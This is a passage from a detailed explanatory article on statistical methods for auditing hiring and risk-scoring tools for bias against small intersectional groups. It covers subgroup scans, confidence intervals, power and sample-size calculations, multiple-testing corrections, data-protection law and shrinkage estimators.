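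If the expected selection rate for the twelve women is 50%, their actual rate of 25% gives a score of 1.6. A group of 1,200 people with the same expected rate and an actual rate of 45% scores 6.0, so the scan would rank a 5-point gap in a large group above a 25-point gap in a tiny one. The auditor can also subtract a penalty for complicated definitions. Boxer and colleagues used a penalty of one point per listed value in a 2023 version of their study. Picking out the twelve from all disabled applicants would take three values (female, over 55, one ethnic group), so the three-point penalty would push their score below zero.

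To test how well the scan detects bias, Boxer and colleagues made 100 artificial data sets from the attributes of real defendants. In each one they distorted the predictions or outcomes for a randomly chosen subgroup, then measured how closely the group the scan found overlapped with the one they had altered. The scan was more accurate than two other methods, the search by Kearns and colleagues and Multiaccuracy Boost. Those methods were nearly as accurate as the scan when the bias affected the entire protected class but did poorly when it affected a small part of it. Their designers built them mainly to correct models, and Boxer and colleagues had to modify both for the comparison.

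In the simulations, the versions of the scan that compare error rates also flagged subgroups with well-calibrated predictions when those subgroups truly had a higher rate of the outcome. An auditor who wants to know whether scores are too high or too low should therefore use the version that compares outcomes among people with similar scores.

### What the scan found in COMPAS and German Credit

Boxer and colleagues applied the scan to data on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among Black men who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44% high risk, compared with 19% of other men. The figures for all Black defendants and all others were 42% and 20%, so narrowing the group to men added little to what an audit by race would show.

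A second result would have been harder to find without a search. Among men with a high-risk label and at most five prior offences, 52% of those aged 25 or over were rearrested, compared with 67% of those under 25. The scores looked well calibrated when Boxer and colleagues compared all older defendants with all younger ones, but the label overstated the risk for this group of older men. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, since police arrest some kinds of people more readily than others.

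The scan also returned some very small groups. One consisted of seven Native American men aged 25 or over, one of whom was rearrested. The comparison group was two Native American women, both of whom were rearrested. The men's group scored 31.2, higher than the 18.7 for a group of 246 young women, probably because the men's expected rate depended heavily on the two women in the comparison group. Boxer and colleagues warn that the scan is reliable only if the model that supplies the expected rates fits the data well, and a comparison group of two is too small to check the fit.

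The 2026 version of the study adds a model trained on German Credit, a standard data set of 1,000 loan applicants, and reports statistically significant intersectional biases in that model too. With so few records, a group defined by three or four attributes would often have only a few members.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor may want to show that a tool works adequately for many groups, not only to find the worst one. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) show how to calculate a limit on each group's disparity so that, in large samples, the chance that any of the limits is wrong is only 5%. They call this *certifying* performance. The method requires only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for people who were not in the training data.

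The method uses the *bootstrap*, which simulates collecting new data by drawing records at random from the existing sample, allowing repeats. For each simulated sample, the auditor calculates how far every group's disparity has moved from its original value, adjusts for group size and records the largest movement. After many repetitions, she finds the value that this largest movement stays within in 95% of samples and uses it to set every group's margin.

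Cherian and Candès set a minimum group mass, which is 1% in one of their examples, because small groups would dominate the calculation if the method adjusted for size in the usual way. Below that minimum, the margin is inversely proportional to the square of the group's mass, so a group with half the minimum mass gets a margin four times as wide as a group at the minimum. The margin for the twelve women would be about 7,000 times as wide as the margin for a group of 1,000 applicants, so the auditor would learn nothing about them from the certificate.

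Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for *flagging* groups that may be badly treated, because a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. This standard limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. In an audit of COMPAS, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged those whose false positive rate appeared to be more than 5 percentage points above average, with an expected share of false alarms of at most 10%.

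### Checking a discovered group on new data

Suppose a fair tool recommends half of all applicants at random, and an auditor searches 140 groups of twelve people each. The chance that at least one group gets two or fewer recommendations is about 93%. If she then looks at twelve new applicants with the same attributes as that group, the chance that two or fewer of them are recommended is about 2%.

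*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) introduced the scan that Boxer and colleagues later extended. Kearns and colleagues criticized the paper, arguing that a search through all possible subgroups risks fitting chance patterns in one data set. The shuffling test and the bootstrap limits both address this problem, but the measured gap for a group that passes either test can still be exaggerated, because the search picked the group partly for a gap that chance had widened. Measuring the gap again on new data avoids this bias.

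The simplest safeguard is to split the records at random, search one half, and test only the group that stands out most on the other half. This works for large groups, but it would leave about six of the twelve women in each half, too few to find a pattern or confirm one. The auditor has to write down the suspicion and check it against later applicants, or run a new test designed around it.

### People whose attributes nobody recorded

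Neither approach works for attributes that are missing from the records, and employers' records often have such gaps. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disability before making a job offer, with an exception for voluntary questions that support affirmative action. Applicants who are asked may decline to answer, and about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics study had no race on record.

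Combining attributes leaves fewer people with complete data. If 40% of applicants state their ethnicity and half of those also state whether they have a disability, the auditor has both answers for only 20% of applicants, or two or three of the twelve women. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, since people who expect discrimination have a reason not to answer. As a partial check, the auditor can calculate the selection rate of everyone who left a question blank.

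Auditors sometimes fill in missing data by guessing ethnicity from names and home addresses, or gender from photographs. When a group is small, even a fairly accurate method can label more non-members than members as belonging to it. Suppose a method correctly identifies 90% of the 2,000 applicants in the women's ethnic group and wrongly assigns 5% of the other 98,000 to it. It labels 6,700 people as members, but only 1,800 of them are. If the tool recommends 25% of the true members and 50% of everyone else, the labelled group's selection rate is 43%, and the measured gap is 7 points instead of 25.

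Errors in inferred attributes are also more common for some groups than others. The programs tested in *Gender Shades* misjudged gender most often for darker-skinned women, so an auditor relying on them would misclassify many of the people she most wanted to study. Many disabilities can't be inferred from a name or a photograph at all. Under New York City's guidance on Local Law 144, a bias audit may not use inferred demographic data.

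Self-reported data are usually better, but not for every purpose. A tool that reads résumés may react to a name that sounds Arab, whatever the applicant's identity. An auditor studying that reaction needs to know how people perceive the name, which she can learn by surveying them.

### Finding more cases or creating them

*Oversampling* means deliberately making a small group a larger share of the sample than it is of the population. The police face search test did this by using equal numbers of custody photographs from each ethnic group. An auditor of a hiring tool could ask disability organisations to find older women willing to take the assessment. The volunteers' selection rate would be an unbiased estimate for women like them, but real applicants may differ in motivation or experience. To calculate figures for the whole population, the auditor would have to reduce the volunteers' weight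 to match the group's true share.

Developers also use "oversampling" to mean copying existing records, which can help in training but is useless in an audit. Ten copies of each of the twelve women's records make 120 rows but add no information. Software that treats the rows as separate people would report a confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

Several employers that use the same tool can combine their records. Local Law 144 allows this, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the joint audit only if it contributed its own data. Pooling could increase a sample of twelve women to several hundred, but it could hide a problem that affects only one employer or job.

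If there are too few historical records, the law allows test data, provided the auditor explains why she needed them and where they came from. She could run a paired test with 500 pairs of fictitious applications, all from women over 55 with names common in one ethnic group. The two applications in each pair would differ only in whether the applicant mentions a disability. Using a generative model to create the applicants is riskier, because a model trained on few examples of a combination may fill in the details from stereotypes or from other groups.

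### Publishing small numbers can identify people

Exact counts, such as 3 of 12 people recommended, give readers the most useful information about a small group, but they may also reveal individual members' results. If a table shows that a tool rejected all three deaf women over 55 who applied for a post, a colleague who knows that one of them applied can tell that the tool rejected her. If the tool had recommended one of the three, that woman would know that it had rejected the other two.

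Local Law 144 can create this problem. At an employer with 200 applicants, a category that makes up less than 2% of applicants has at most three people, yet the rules require the employer to publish the category's size and selection rate.

Statistical agencies often withhold small counts from their tables, but readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. If a company reports that 40 women over 55 applied and that 37 of them had no disability, readers can work out that three had a disability, even if the company withholds that number. To prevent this, the company has to withhold a second figure. Comparing this year's table with last year's can reveal a hidden number in the same way.

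Adding random noise protects people more reliably. With a common form of differential privacy and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Noise of that size barely affects a count of 50,000, but it could turn 3 recommendations into 0 or 6, so the noise that hides whether any one of the twelve women is in the data can also obscure how the tool treated them.

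The auditor can give the exact counts to a regulator bound by confidentiality and publish only that the group had fewer than 20 members and that she couldn't assess it.

### What EU law allows

In the European Union, the auditor may need legal permission to look at the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. These categories cover two of the twelve women's four attributes, ethnicity and disability, but not sex or age. Explicit consent is one exception, though regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse.

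Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most hiring tools, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and its reuse, protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes, and record why they needed it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

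A provider also may not share the data with other parties. This protects applicants, but it makes independent audits difficult. The 2024 version of the article covers companies that develop a tool or sell it under their own name, so an employer that only uses one needs another legal basis for collecting ethnicity and disability data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act had scheduled for August 2026. An employer planning an audit should check the amended text and when it applies before asking applicants for such data.

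## How many people a group needs before a test can detect harm

Even if the auditor has permission to use the data and every applicant has stated their age, sex, ethnicity and disability status, she has only twelve women to judge by. The tool recommended three of them, or 25%, compared with 50% of applicants overall.

The 25% is exact for the women who applied, because the twelve are all the applicants with this combination of attributes. It is an uncertain estimate of how often the tool recommends such women in general, including those who apply next year. Another twelve would have had different work histories, and the tool might have recommended five or six of them. Statisticians call the difference between the rate in the observed group and the long-run rate *sampling error*.

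### What three out of twelve can show

If a tool recommends 3 of 12 women and 50% of the comparison group, the women's impact ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. Two more recommendations would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes. Even a tool that recommends half of such women in the long run would fail the rule in about 19% of groups of twelve.

The exact 95% confidence interval for the women's selection rate runs from about 5% to 57%. If the true rate were at the upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of selecting three or fewer women, and if it were at the lower end, there would be the same chance of selecting three or more. The interval includes both 50% and 10%, so the result is compatible with a fair tool and with one that recommends one such woman in ten.

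A *significance test* measures how surprising a result would be if the tool were fair. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of a result at least as extreme as three recommendations out of twelve (three or fewer, or nine or more) would be 14.6%. This chance is the *p-value*. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 5%, which in a group of twelve requires two or fewer recommendations, or ten or more.

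The test has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a disparity that exists. If the tool's true recommendation rate for such women were 25%, the test would detect the disparity 39% of the time. At 40%, right at the four-fifths limit, it would do so about 8% of the time. Any harm it did detect would look severe, because the highest count it would flag, two out of twelve, is 33 points below the overall rate.

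Perfect results in a small group also prove little. Suppose the auditor could check the tool's predictions against the women's later performance and found no errors in twelve cases. The true error rate could still be as high as about 26%, since a tool with that rate has a 2.5% chance of getting all twelve right. She would need 72 error-free cases to bring this upper limit below 5%.

### The sample-size formula

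To plan an audit, the auditor chooses the smallest disparity she wants to be able to detect and works out how many people that takes. Let $p_0$ be the comparison rate and $p_1$ the group's true rate. The number of group members she needs is

$$n = \left( \frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1} \right)^2.$$

$z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The formula assumes that the comparison group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly. The test flags any observed rate more than 1.96 standard errors below 50%. For 80% of results to fall below that line, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors lower, which puts it 2.8 standard errors below 50%.

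To detect a true rate of 40% against 50%, the formula gives

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96 \times 0.50 + 0.84 \times 0.49}{0.10} \right)^2 \approx 194.$$

The twelve women make up 0.012% of applicants, so an auditor would need about 1.6 million applications to find 194 like them. At 100,000 applications a year, that would take more than 16 years, and the company would probably have replaced the tool by then.

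| True selection rate (50% overall) | Members needed to test one group | Applicants needed | Members needed when testing 140 groups | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29 | 240,000 | 74 | 620,000 |
| 40% | 194 | 1.6 million | 480 | 4 million |
| 45% | 783 | 6.5 million | 1,940 | 16 million |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The formula is approximate, especially for groups as small as 29.

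Measuring error rates takes still larger groups, because only some members count towards each rate. An auditor who wants the tool's false negative rate can use only the women who would have done the job well. If only half of the women would have, she needs a group twice as large.

She can also use the formula to find the smallest gap the test is likely to detect in a group of a given size. For twelve people and a power of 80%, this *minimum detectable effect* is about 37 points, so the tool would have to recommend no more than about 13% of such women for the test to have that power. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on artificial patient records for 16 diseases, with patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by income or housing. Across the groupings, the number of diseases with a significant disparity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap and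 0.78 with the gap divided by its minimum detectable effect. Whether a disparity is significant therefore depends partly on how many people are in the group.

### Testing many groups

A fair tool will fail about one in twenty tests at the 5% level, so an auditor who tests 140 groups should expect about seven false alarms. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The tool then fails a group's test only if the p-value is below 0.036%, and the chance of any false alarm among the 140 is at most 5%.

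The last two columns of the table show the effect of the correction. To detect a rate of 40% in any one group, the auditor now needs about 480 members instead of 194. The correction also makes harm to the twelve women impossible to detect, because even if the tool rejected all of them, the p-value would be 0.049%, which is still above the corrected threshold.

A milder correction, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by 140, the next with twice that figure, and so on. This helps when the tool treats many groups badly, because each real disparity loosens the limit for the next group. The correction helps the twelve women very little if they are the only group the tool harms.

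An auditor who named the women's group before looking at the results, as the only one she would test, needs no correction.

### A fair tool that looks unfair

Many audits use no significance test and report only the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. When groups are small, that gap makes almost any tool look unfair. Suppose a tool's true recommendation rate is 50% in all 140 groups, and each group has 30 members. On average, the lowest observed rate will be about 26% and the highest about 74%. The worst-off group's impact ratio (its rate divided by the highest rate) will be around 0.36, while the four-fifths rule requires at least 0.8. Each group would need about 550 members before a fair tool typically passed.

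*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap and the worst-to-best ratio. All six overstated the true differences. In simulations that divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compares a tool's results across 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore conclude that the tool is less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages. Combining attributes also creates more groups, so an audit of combinations will tend to make a tool look worse than an audit of single attributes, regardless of how fair the tool is.

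For one of the six measures, the variance of the rates across groups, Lum and colleagues could work out the size of the overstatement. It equals the average sampling variance of the groups' rates, so an auditor can subtract it:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} \frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $r_g$ a group's observed rate and $n_g$ its size. In the example with 140 groups of 30, the observed rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the correction brings the estimate back to roughly zero.

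Auditors often use the bootstrap to put a confidence interval around the corrected figure, but each simulated sample adds random variation to what is already in the data. In Lum and colleagues' simulations of 100 groups with identical true performance, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction. When they subtracted the random variation from both sources, the interval contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

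The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on Adult Income, a data set of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in how often the model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

This method estimates how much a tool's treatment varies across groups, but an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the tool treats the twelve women badly.

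### A test that adapts to the size of the group

The significance test from Ferrara and colleagues, mentioned earlier as an alternative to fixed tolerances, compares a group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else. It uses one of two calculations, depending on the number of people.

For large groups they use a *Wald test*, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_S(1-r_S)}{n_S} + \frac{r_{\bar S}(1-r_{\bar S})}{n_{\bar S}}},$$

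where $S$ is the group and $\bar S$ everyone outside it. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the test flags the group. In a large group this can expose a gap that a fixed limit of 10 points would miss, as it did for one group in the Adult Income data.

Like the formula of Himmelreich and colleagues, the Wald test is unreliable in small groups, because its standard error falls to zero as the observed rate approaches 0% or 100%. One group in the Adult Income data consisted of two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The model predicted a low income for both. The Wald interval for their gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two.

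Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian test when either the group or everyone else includes fewer than 30 people who were selected or fewer than 30 who were not. The test starts from a *prior*, which states how plausible each selection rate is before seeing the data. By default, the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The test combines the prior with the observed counts, draws many plausible pairs of rates for the group and everyone else, and computes the gap between the rates in each pair. It flags the group if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero. For the two girls, this interval ran from −19 to +49 percentage points, so the test did not flag them.

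Applied to the twelve women, the methods disagree:

| Method | 95% interval for the women's selection rate | Includes 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.5% to 49.5% | No |
| Exact | 5% to 57% | Yes |
| Bayesian, default prior | 9% to 54% | Yes |

An auditor who used the large-sample formula here would report discrimination without enough evidence. The Bayesian calculation also gives a probability of about 95% that the tool's true rate for such women is below 50%. This is more informative than "not significant", but it depends on a prior under which a rate of 5% is as plausible as one of 50%.

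The choice of prior affects the result most when data are scarce. For a group of twelve Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65, the default prior gave an interval from −17.6 to +17.6 points. A strong prior based on the training data gave an interval from −15.6 to +1.1 for the same group, which is close to a finding of harm. Auditors should therefore choose the prior before they see the results.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the smallest group in which their test could find harm, which they call the *resolution limit*. It depends on the tool's overall rejection rate. If the tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 the tool must reject everyone. Rejection is so common in this case that even 34 rejections in a row would happen by chance about 2.8% of the time ($0.9^{34}$). If the tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of five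 is enough if all five are rejected, and a group of ten needs at least nine rejections.

With a group of twelve women, the test could not detect harm if the hiring tool rejected more than about 75% of all applicants, even if it rejected all twelve women. Many employers reject far more than 75% of applicants. At a rejection rate of 90%, the company would need about 290,000 applications to have 35 such women, and the test would still not detect harm if the tool recommended one of them.

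The limits assume one test at the 5% level. Ferrara and colleagues' procedure applies this level to each group separately, so an auditor who tests 140 groups with it would still have to correct for the number of tests, which raises the limits.

### Using significance during training

Developers can make a model fairer by adding a penalty for gaps between groups to the error it minimises in training. If many groups are tiny, most of the gaps are noise, and the model loses accuracy by correcting disparities that don't exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a training method called SAFER that penalises a gap only where the data support it. In simplified form, the penalty is

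$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; |\text{gap}_g| - 1.96 \times \text{standard error}_g\bigr).$$

The actual method uses a smooth version of this formula. It estimates the standard error by comparing how well equal and unequal rates fit the data, which avoids the Wald formula's failure in tiny groups. In one comparison, a version that used the Wald formula put 99% of its penalty on 2.7% of the groups, all of them tiny ones where the standard error had collapsed.

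The paper compared how accurate SAFER and six alternatives remained while halving the average *significant excess*, the part of each group's gap that chance could not explain. It measured accuracy by log loss, which is lower when predicted probabilities are better and equals 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five data sets. It scored 0.383 on Adult Income, where the next best method scored 0.411, and it led by 0.001 to 0.009 on the other four.

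On the German Credit dataset, with 500 training records and about 32 groups, an ordinary model had almost no statistically significant gaps, so SAFER left its log loss at about 0.53 even with a heavy penalty. Without the significance threshold, the same penalty raised the log loss to 0.69, which made the predictions nearly worthless.

However, the scoring favours SAFER, because a real disparity in a tiny group has a significant excess of zero and a method is not penalised for ignoring it. An experiment with artificial data is more informative because the true gaps were known. Some groups had a true positive rate 15 points below that of a large reference group. A standard penalty reduced the gap in the smallest of these groups by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 on new data, because it had mostly corrected noise. SAFER, at a similar log loss, reduced the gap by 9.8 points on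 the training data and 7.1 on new data. It may do better because it changes the model only in ways that data from larger groups support, and some of those changes also help the small groups.

The same experiment shows how often a significance test misses real harm. The 15-point gap was significant in about 9% of runs when a group had 5 members with a positive outcome, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. For the twelve women in the hiring example, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors by SAFER's measure, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. SAFER would therefore do nothing for them beyond applying a very small extra term that covers every group.

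### What an inconclusive result means

Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit can have three explanations: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result is the same in each case. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) gives a similar warning about models that predict how students will do: researchers mistake a non-significant p-value for evidence of fairness when it may only reflect a shortage of data.

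One set of simulations used 1,000 artificial students, with the same 10% error rate in every group, and ran each setting 100 times. With a group of ten, the middle 90% of the measured gaps in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points. A researcher who ran the study once could therefore report bias for or against the group even though the model had none.

Chance can also skew some measures in one direction. The *AUC* is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen student with the outcome above a randomly chosen one without it. In a group of ten where 10% had the outcome, the measured difference in AUC ranged from −0.339 to +0.121, so chance alone tended to make the model look worse for the small group. Only one student in such a group has the outcome, so the group's AUC depends entirely on where the model ranks that student.

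Even a large data set can contain too few people from the relevant groups for a conclusive comparison. Choi and colleagues trained a model to predict graduation from the records of 3,630 real students. It wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women who dropped out and 61.6% of the men who did. The 95% interval for this 6.3-point gap ran from −2.8 to +15.3 points, which includes zero. The test data contained only about 210 dropouts of each sex.

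Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for groups that researchers cannot enlarge, but Ferrara and colleagues found that it gives intervals that are far too narrow for tiny groups. Ferrara and colleagues are right about counts and rates. If a tool makes no errors on twelve people, every bootstrap sample also contains no errors, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Choi and colleagues use a formula instead for the gap between two rates, and keep the bootstrap for measures such as the AUC, for which simple formulas are harder to find. But if a group has ten students and only one positive case, resampling cannot make up for the missing students.

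*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved when its result isn't significant, and publishing the raw gap, the interval, the group's size and the minimum detectable effect alongside the test. So that readers don't mistake the result for the twelve women for a pass, the auditor could write: "The tool recommended 3 of 12. Its long-run rate for such applicants could be anywhere from 5% to 57%. If the true rate were 40%, this test would have had about an 8% chance of detecting the difference." The auditor should choose the 40% before seeing the data, because a power calculation based on the observed gap only restates the p-value.

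The paper suggests resolving such a case by collecting more data, pooling the group with others, or using a different kind of evidence, such as which features the tool uses and how they relate to the protected attribute. For instance, the auditor can check whether the tool lowers scores for career gaps by examining how it works, without data on any of the twelve women. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment, since a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their scores. If it predicts better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. Training the second model also requires data on many group members, so the method would suit disabled women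 in general better than the twelve.

### Who should bear the burden

When the data are inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues compare their optimistic test to the rule "innocent until proven guilty", with the model as the accused, and their pessimistic test reverses the burden. They think the choice between the tests should depend on the ethical risks of the decision. If the standard is that the tool should recommend at least 40% of every group, neither side can prove its case, because the women's interval of 5% to 57% includes 40%. The company therefore wins under the optimistic test and loses under the pessimistic one. The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* put the burden on the Black woman who sued, so the small numbers counted against her.

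Reversing the burden of proof would barely reduce the amount of data needed. To show with the same confidence and power that a fair tool's rate for a group is above 40%, a company would need about 191 members of that group, compared with the 194 needed to prove a ten-point harm.

The main objection to making companies prove fairness is that no hiring tool could pass for all 415 groups. A company that gave up its tool would go back to human recruiters, and twelve women would be too few to prove that the recruiters were fair either. The argument for making companies prove fairness is that they chose the tool, keep the records and can run further tests, while each woman knows only her own result. Presuming that the tool is fair also gives a company a reason not to look for more data.

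The objection has most force against a ban. It has much less against requiring the company to investigate further. The 5% level suits findings with serious consequences, because it keeps false alarms rare at the expense of missing most harm to small groups. An auditor who is only deciding where to look next can accept more false alarms:

| Investigate if the tool recommends at most | Chance of investigating a fair tool | Chance of catching a true rate of 25% |
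|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 2% | 39% |
| 3 of 12 | 7% | 65% |
| 4 of 12 | 19% | 84% |

The last row shows the four-fifths rule. For a group of twelve, failing the rule is poor evidence of harm, but it is a reasonable basis for starting an investigation. Applying the rule to all 140 groups would produce dozens of false alarms, so it works best for a short list of groups that the auditor has reason to suspect are being harmed.

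The company should pay for the investigation, since it can produce evidence that the women cannot. It could commission the paired test described earlier instead of waiting 16 years for 194 real applicants. If it refuses, it should no longer be able to cite the small number of women as a defence.

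## Estimating error rates for small groups with data from similar groups

The twelve women's own selection rate, 3 of 12 or 25%, doesn't use the other 99,988 applications. *Shrinkage* reduces noise by pulling a small group's estimate towards that of similar or larger groups. It works for error rates as well as selection rates, and usually makes estimates for small groups more accurate, but it can also hide the harm an auditor is looking for.

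### Adding twenty imaginary applicants

Suppose the auditor's prior knowledge is worth 20 people at 50%, as if she had already seen 20 such women and the tool had recommended 10 of them. Adding the real women gives

$$\frac{3 + 10}{12 + 20} = \frac{13}{32} \approx 41\%.$$

The estimate is a weighted average, with 12/32 of the weight on the women's own rate and 20/32 on the prior. If the tool had recommended 300 of 1,200 women, the same prior would move the estimate only from 25% to 25.4%.

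The raw rate is correct on average, but if the true rate is 40%, it is typically off by about 14 points (the square root of the mean squared error). The shrunk estimate is then 6 points too high on average, but it varies much less, so it is typically off by only 8 points. If the true rate is 25%, the raw rate is more accurate: it is typically off by 13 points, compared with 16 for the shrunk estimate. With this prior, shrinkage improves accuracy only if the true rate is within about 20 points of 50%.

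### Dirichlet priors

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, call this kind of imaginary data a *Dirichlet prior*. It is the same smoothing that they apply to differential fairness. With a smoothing constant $\alpha$, the estimated rate of outcome $y$ in group $g$ is

$$\frac{N_{y,g} + \alpha}{N_g + k\alpha},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes. The example above uses $\alpha = 10$. The default prior in Ferrara and colleagues' test for small groups corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, which gives 4 of 14, or 29%.

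A prior of this form pulls every group towards 50%, even if the tool recommends only 10% of applicants. With $\alpha = 10$, a group with 1 recommendation in 12 would get an estimate of 34%. The auditor can avoid this by centring the prior on the overall rate, adding 2 imaginary recommendations and 18 imaginary rejections. The estimate is then 3 of 32, or 9%.

### Hierarchical models

A Dirichlet prior ignores which groups resemble one another. The twelve women share their sex with 50,000 applicants, their age band with 15,000 and their disability status with 8,000. A *hierarchical model* uses these larger groups to estimate an effect for each attribute, then adds a term for the exact combination:

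$$\text{log odds}_g = c + \beta_{\text{sex}} + \beta_{\text{age}} + \beta_{\text{ethnicity}} + \beta_{\text{disability}} + u_g.$$

Adding effects on the log-odds scale cannot produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. The term $u_g$ is the group's interaction, which the model pulls towards zero unless the group has enough data to justify a different value.

Foulds and colleagues tested how well several models could estimate differential fairness, $\varepsilon$, from 1% of two data sets. The table shows how far each model's estimates were, on average, from the value they obtained with all the data.

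| Method | Adult Income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Dirichlet prior | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian regression without interactions | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.34 | 0.39 |

They recommend the hierarchical model because it was reliable across data sets, though the model without interactions did better on COMPAS. They judged the models against the median of all the models' full-data estimates, so the test measures stability more than accuracy.

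The amount of shrinkage follows from a short formula. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the interactions across groups and $\sigma^2/n$ is the sampling variance of a group's raw average, the weight on the group's own data is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The rest of the weight goes to the additive prediction, the value predicted from the group's separate attributes. The group's own result therefore gets less weight if the group is small, if its members vary a lot, or if interactions in other groups are small.

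Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, give an example from the reading scores of 5,451 German students in 40 groups. One group had 14 boys from non-immigrant families whose parents had high-status jobs but no university entrance certificate. They averaged 463 points, while the additive prediction was 505. The model gave 18% of the weight to the boys' own average and the rest to the additive prediction, for an estimate of 497. Nobody knows whether their low average was bad luck in sampling or a real disadvantage.

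Leckie and colleagues also derived formulas to compare three estimates: the raw average, one shrunk towards the overall average, and one shrunk towards the additive prediction. The last was the most accurate overall. In a typical scenario with ten people per group, its variance was about 98% lower than that of the raw average. The formulas assume that the hierarchical model is correct. Leckie and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the attributes' separate effects explain 60–95% of the variation between groups in most published applications.

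### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, fit a regression to the groups' raw rates. It has a variable for each attribute value and one for each exact combination. It can also include explanatory variables, such as patients' average number of earlier hospital stays. The regression chooses coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

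$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{\sigma^2}\,(\text{prediction}_g - \text{raw rate}_g)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The first part gives more weight to large groups, and the second penalises large coefficients. The regression reproduces the raw rates when $\lambda$ is zero and gives every group the same rate when $\lambda$ is very large. The auditor chooses a value in between by fitting the regression to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

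To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to select diabetes patients for extra care after they leave hospital. They treated 73,988 American hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. A sample had 620 women over 80, but only 6 of them were Hispanic, and nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients. The researchers estimated six measures for each group, including the selection rate and the false negative rate, and compared the estimates with the population values.

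Structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well. Herlihy and colleagues prefer structured regression because it can include explanatory variables and has an established way to compute confidence intervals. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. But that rate is an average over all groups, so the intervals could still be wrong for an unusual group.

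### Data from other users of the same tool

Many employers may use the same hiring tool, and each may have a few applicants with the same rare combination. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a shrinkage method for this situation. The employers share only each group's size, its average result, and an estimate of how much individual results vary. The method uses the other employers' figures to set the prior for each employer's estimates. The prior has a separate setting for how much results vary by sex, by age, and by each combination of the two.

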